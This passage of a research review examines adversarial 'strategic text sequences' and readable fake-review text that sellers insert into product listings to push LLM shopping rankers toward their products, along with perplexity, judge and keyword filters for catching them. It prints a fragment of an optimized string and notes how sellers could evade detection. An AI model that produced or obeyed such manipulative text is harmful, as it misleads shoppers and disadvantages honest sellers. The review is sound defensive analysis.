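Hu also co-wrote the GEO-BENCH paper, so the three tests are not all independent of one another. Tang and colleagues and Xing and colleagues were each presenting a competing method, which gave them a reason to want STS to do badly. Tang and colleagues describe an extensive search for the best settings for StealthRank but mention no such search for STS. Xing and colleagues write that they tuned every method under the same trial budget, which is fairer, but they don't give the settings they chose for STS.

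GEO-BENCH is less open to this suspicion because it introduces no new method for raising ranks, and its results are about as poor for the group's earlier methods as for STS. On STSData, StealthRank gained 0.04 and Xing and colleagues' method 0.02. Besides the weaknesses already described, GEO-BENCH ran each optimizer with a single random seed, so a second search might have found better strings, just as it might have in 2024.

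One group that does not include Hu has also rerun STS. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026) generated strings on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on commercial models with products from Amazon. They describe the gains as limited. This tests whether the strings transfer to other models, which the next section covers, and does not change the evidence for the original result on Llama-2.

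No independent group appears to have published a repeat of the 2024 experiment itself, with Llama-2, the JSON catalog and the request for an affordable machine. Repeating it would be fairly easy, as the code and catalogs are public. Running several searches for each of the ten coffee machines would show whether the results for ColdBrew Master and QuickBrew Express were typical. Changing the prompt, the product format and the model one at a time would show which changes make the effect disappear.

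## Detection and tests on commercial systems

A shopping site can inspect every listing before its ranking model processes it, so a seller who adds a string to a product page also has to get the string past the site. The string that Kumar and Lakkaraju print includes `necessarily phys*) ### Das Cold`, which resembles few honest product descriptions.

### Perplexity filters

The standard automatic check for garbled text is a perplexity filter. A language model reads the description and assigns each token the probability that it would come next. For a text with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the perplexity is

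$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 30 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 30 equally likely tokens. The site sets a threshold and flags any description that scores above it.

GCG minimizes the same kind of sum, but only over the words of the target phrase, so the search does nothing to keep the string itself readable.

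In GEO-BENCH, adding an STS multiplied a description's perplexity by an average of 8.97, as measured with Vicuna-7B. This was the largest increase among the 15 methods. StealthRank, which tries to keep its text fluent, came second at 4.32.

Average perplexity understates how unusual the string is, because the ordinary sentences around it lower the score. If the string makes up a share $w$ of the tokens and has perplexity $P_s$, and the rest of the description has perplexity $P_d$, then adding the string multiplies the listing's perplexity by roughly $(P_s/P_d)^w$. For a string that fills 30% of the listing, a ratio of 8.97 implies that the string's perplexity is about 1,500 times the description's. If the same string filled only 3% of a long product page, the ratio would be about 1.25, and a filter that scored the whole page would probably miss it.

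Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, avoid this dilution by measuring perplexity in windows of ten tokens and judging each listing by its highest-scoring window. They didn't test STS, but they ran the filter on 1,776 texts released by the StealthRank team. It flagged 22% of them, along with one of 429 honest descriptions. They had set the threshold, a perplexity of 20,000, on other data that contained no optimized strings. A threshold of about 8,757, chosen afterwards using the test data, would have caught between 23% and 63% of the texts, depending on which model had produced them, and flagged 1% of the honest descriptions. STS should be easier to catch because GCG doesn't reward fluency, but nobody has measured how much easier with this filter.

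Perplexity figures from different papers are hard to compare. Xing and colleagues measure the description and the added text together, and report perplexities of 92, 113 and 151 for the STS on books, cameras and coffee machines with Llama-3.1-8B. Tang and colleagues' StealthRank figures cover different text, so a higher number there doesn't mean a more garbled string. Across Xing and colleagues' results, the STS figures range from 26 to 240. The lowest, for books on Vicuna-7B, is within the range of their own method, which they designed to produce readable text. Some strategic text sequences may therefore be much less conspicuous than the one Kumar and Lakkaraju printed in 2024.

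### Judges and keyword lists

A site can also use a language model to check whether a listing looks manipulated. Nimase and colleagues prompted Qwen2.5-14B to judge whether each description contained content meant to influence a ranking system rather than inform a buyer. They used the probability of "Yes" as a score and set the threshold so that the model flagged 6% of honest descriptions, averaged over five datasets. It flagged all 30 STS edits. Nimase and colleagues then replaced each flagged description with its original, which left STS with no gain in rank, though the strings had barely raised any ranks before the replacement.

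Whether an LLM judge flags manipulated text seems to depend heavily on what it is asked. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, score listings for five persuasion devices, such as appeals to authority and attacks on competitors. It flagged none of the StealthRank texts, whereas the judge in GEO-BENCH flagged every StealthRank edit. The two groups used different judge models and texts, so the question may not account for the whole gap. But garbled text contains no persuasion for a judge to find, so an STS would probably also pass a check that looks only for persuasion.

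The keyword filter in GEO-BENCH also misses most STS edits. It looks for 24 words and 54 phrases, including "best" and "top choice", and flagged one of 30 edits (3%). GCG picks tokens for their effect on the model's output, and these are often word fragments and punctuation, though they can include promotional words. With a shorter list, Xing and colleagues found flagged terms somewhat more often, especially in the strings optimized on Vicuna-7B.

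People find this sort of text easy to spot. Jin and colleagues showed 20 annotators product text with and without additions, one kind being a 20-token string optimized on Llama-3.1-8B, much like an STS. The annotators judged 98.5% of the samples with such strings to be manipulated, compared with 12% of the unaltered ones. Xing and colleagues left STS out of their human evaluation because its language was so obviously unnatural. But a shopper who reads only the assistant's answer might never see the string, so these results matter mainly for moderators and visitors to the product page.

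### The cost of a filter

A filter that catches every STS is still a poor one if it flags too many honest sellers. Nimase and colleagues set the judge's threshold to flag 5% of honest descriptions in four other datasets. On STSData, the same threshold flagged 13 of 30 honest descriptions (43%). Including STSData in the calibration reduced this to five of 30. The 6% threshold that caught every STS flags descriptions more readily, so it must have flagged at least those five.

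This looks like a calibration problem rather than a limit on what the judge can distinguish. On STSData, the judge scored practically every description with an STS higher than every honest one. A threshold chosen for that catalog alone could have caught nearly all the strings with hardly any false alarms. A site would need to set a separate threshold for each kind of product and recheck it when sellers change how they write.

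When manipulation is rare, even a filter with a low error rate can flag more honest listings than manipulated ones. Suppose one listing in 1,000 contains an STS, and a filter catches all of these but also flags 6% of honest listings. It would flag about 60 honest listings for each real case. At the 1.2% error rate that Yu and colleagues report for their full system, it would flag about 12, which is still too many to penalize without a human check. Yu and colleagues record the reason for each flag so that sellers can appeal.

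None of the sellers in these tests tried to evade the judge. A real seller could add a penalty for unnatural text to the search, which would not necessarily make the string less effective. When Xing and colleagues removed the readability term from their method, perplexity rose from 14 to 75 and the mean rank worsened from 3.69 to 5.01. In GEO-BENCH, the judge detected only 55% of the edits their full method produced, though those edits gained little rank under an unfamiliar prompt. The high detection rates for STS therefore apply to the method as published in 2024, and a seller who adapted it could probably evade detection more often.

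### Optimized strings on commercial models

A seller who targets a closed commercial model has to optimize the strategic text sequence (STS) on an open model and hope that it transfers. Two groups have tested this transfer directly, and their results conflict.

Nimase and colleagues took the 30 strings they had optimized on Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on GPT-4o-mini. The average gain was −0.002, a loss of about a fiftieth of a place. The same strings had barely worked on Llama itself, so this test can't show whether effective strings would transfer.

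Jin and colleagues ran STS as a baseline for their method, CORE. They collected real Amazon listings in 15 categories, with 200 products in each, and gave commercial models the top ten search results for each product. The target product was always the last of the ten. For STS they used one category, Home & Kitchen, and again optimized the strings on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of targets that reached each position. The last column shows results for the better of CORE's two kinds of readable text.

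| Model | STS, first place | STS, top five | Readable CORE text, first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.5% | 54.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.5% | 53.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude 4 | 33.5% | 57.0% | 83.5% |
| Grok 3 | 30.0% | 52.0% | 78.5% |

Without added text, no target reached the top five. STS produced much smaller gains than CORE's readable text. But moving a product from last place to first in almost a third of trials, on models the optimizer never used, would be a strong result for STS. It is far better than any result STS achieved in the reruns on open models.

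The difference could come from the test setups. GEO-BENCH ran the search for only 500 iterations, used a smaller OpenAI model, and shuffled the products. Jin and colleagues kept the target last, and their models apparently repeated the order of the search results so closely that the last product never rose without help. GEO-BENCH's use of a median rank over ten orders can't explain the difference, because Jin and colleagues' median rank rose by about five places, with more than half of their targets reaching the top five.

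In that situation, almost any conspicuous addition might attract enough attention to change the order. The four STS results are close together, which fits this explanation. If each figure comes from 200 trials, its standard error is about three percentage points, so the true success rate could be the same on all four models. Equal rates would be surprising if the strings exploited some quirk of Llama-3.1-8B, but natural if the models were reacting to the mere presence of odd text. A test with random tokens of the same length would distinguish the two explanations, but Jin and colleagues don't report one.

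The zero baseline may also be unusually favorable. Yu and colleagues used CORE's ranking prompt and Amazon data from six of its categories, again with the target last, but with GPT-4o-mini as the ranker, and 7.1% of unaltered targets reached the top three. This shows that a target in last place doesn't always stay near the bottom, though it doesn't directly contradict the zero baseline because the model is different.

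Xing and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5.1 from November 2025, with two later gradient-based methods but not with STS. On cameras from STSData, their own method averaged a rank of 5.76 and StealthRank averaged 5.95, both slightly worse than the 5.5 they expect with no added text. Xing and colleagues write that readable adversarial text keeps "partial effectiveness" on closed models, but these results better fit their more cautious statement that they don't claim to compromise closed rankers reliably.

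All of these tests sent product lists straight to a model. None put a strategic text sequence on a live page for a search engine to find, so they don't cover retrieval, spam filtering or any other processing a company does before the text reaches its model.

### Readable text that steers recommendations

Sellers' text can influence commercial systems even if strategic text sequences do not. The best evidence comes from text that a person could read. Fredrik Nestaas, Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr, in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025), found that carefully written web pages led the deployed search engines Bing and Perplexity to promote the attacker's products and discredit competitors. Samuel Pfrommer and colleagues, in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (2024), used an automated search to write text that promoted low-ranked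 products, and found that the text also worked on Perplexity's production system.

These two studies are closer to a real seller's situation than any test of STS because they tested attacks on publicly used engines without access to the models' weights. They don't show that gradient-based strings work, since neither result depends on gibberish.

Nimase and colleagues adapted the automated search from Pfrommer and colleagues for GEO-BENCH. The search queried Llama-3.1-8B with the same ranking prompt that the test used, and it gained more than any other method on that model. The same texts gained 0.096 on GPT-4o-mini, a little under one place in a list of ten. Ordinary rewriting, with no access to the ranker, gained up to 0.082 there. Both gains are modest but clearly larger than the zero gain from STS on GPT-4o-mini, although the STS figure covers only STSData.

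Jin and colleagues report much bigger effects for CORE's readable text, which imitates either a customer's review or a chain of reasoning that ends by choosing the target. With the better kind for each setting, the target came first in 80.3% of trials on average and reached the top five in 91.4%. Annotators had trouble recognizing the fake reviews and judged only 18.4% of them to be manipulated, close to the 12% for unaltered text.

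A later test with the same kind of text found lower rates. Yu and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the CORE paper, ran its released optimization code with GPT-4o-mini on Amazon products and web passages. The reasoning text put its target first in 32.8% of cases and the review text in 55.6%. The model, the web passages, or both could account for the drop. The effect is still large, and unlike the STS result, it has held up in a second set of experiments, though not yet in an independent one.

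Readable text is also harder to filter by perplexity. The ten-token window filter that caught 22% of the StealthRank texts caught only 3% of CORE's reasoning texts and 5% of its reviews when used alone with a threshold set for 1% false alarms. With its persuasion judge, Yu and colleagues' system detected 90% of the reasoning texts and 96% of the reviews. So a site that wants to catch both gibberish and sales talk needs at least two kinds of filter.

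Readable text is more practical for a seller because it doesn't require the model's weights or expensive hardware, and it is more likely to pass a perplexity filter. In most of these tests, it also raised the product's rank more.

### When several sellers compete

The competitive advantage that Kumar and Lakkaraju warn about depends on what rival sellers do. Nestaas and colleagues describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each seller has a reason to manipulate the model but all are worse off when everyone does.

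Invented sales figures for two sellers show how this works.

| | Rival is honest | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| Seller is honest | 50 | 20 |
| Seller manipulates | 70 | 40 |

The seller sells more by manipulating, whatever the rival does. If the rival stays honest, the seller sells 70 instead of 50, and if the rival manipulates, the seller sells 40 instead of 20. The rival faces the same choice, so both manipulate and sell 40 each, although they would have sold 50 each by staying honest. The lost sales represent shoppers who stop trusting recommendations that no longer match their requests. Shoppers lose too, because everyone gets worse answers.

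Jin and colleagues ran a small contest of this kind. They took the top three search results for each product and gave one an optimized string, one reasoning text and one a fake review, then tried every order. The product with the string came last in 66% to 76% of trials and first in no more than 9%, even when it started at the top of the list. A string that looks useful against products whose listings are unaltered can be nearly ineffective against products promoted with readable text. The contest used CORE's strings, which had performed almost the same as STS in the earlier comparison.

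The dilemma exists only if sellers benefit from manipulation, and a site can change that. In GEO-BENCH, a flagged description reverts to its original text, so a seller who gets caught is no worse off than before. Yu and colleagues instead move flagged listings to the bottom of the ranking. With that penalty and a filter that catches most garbled text, a seller should expect an STS to do more harm than good, even if all its rivals manipulate.
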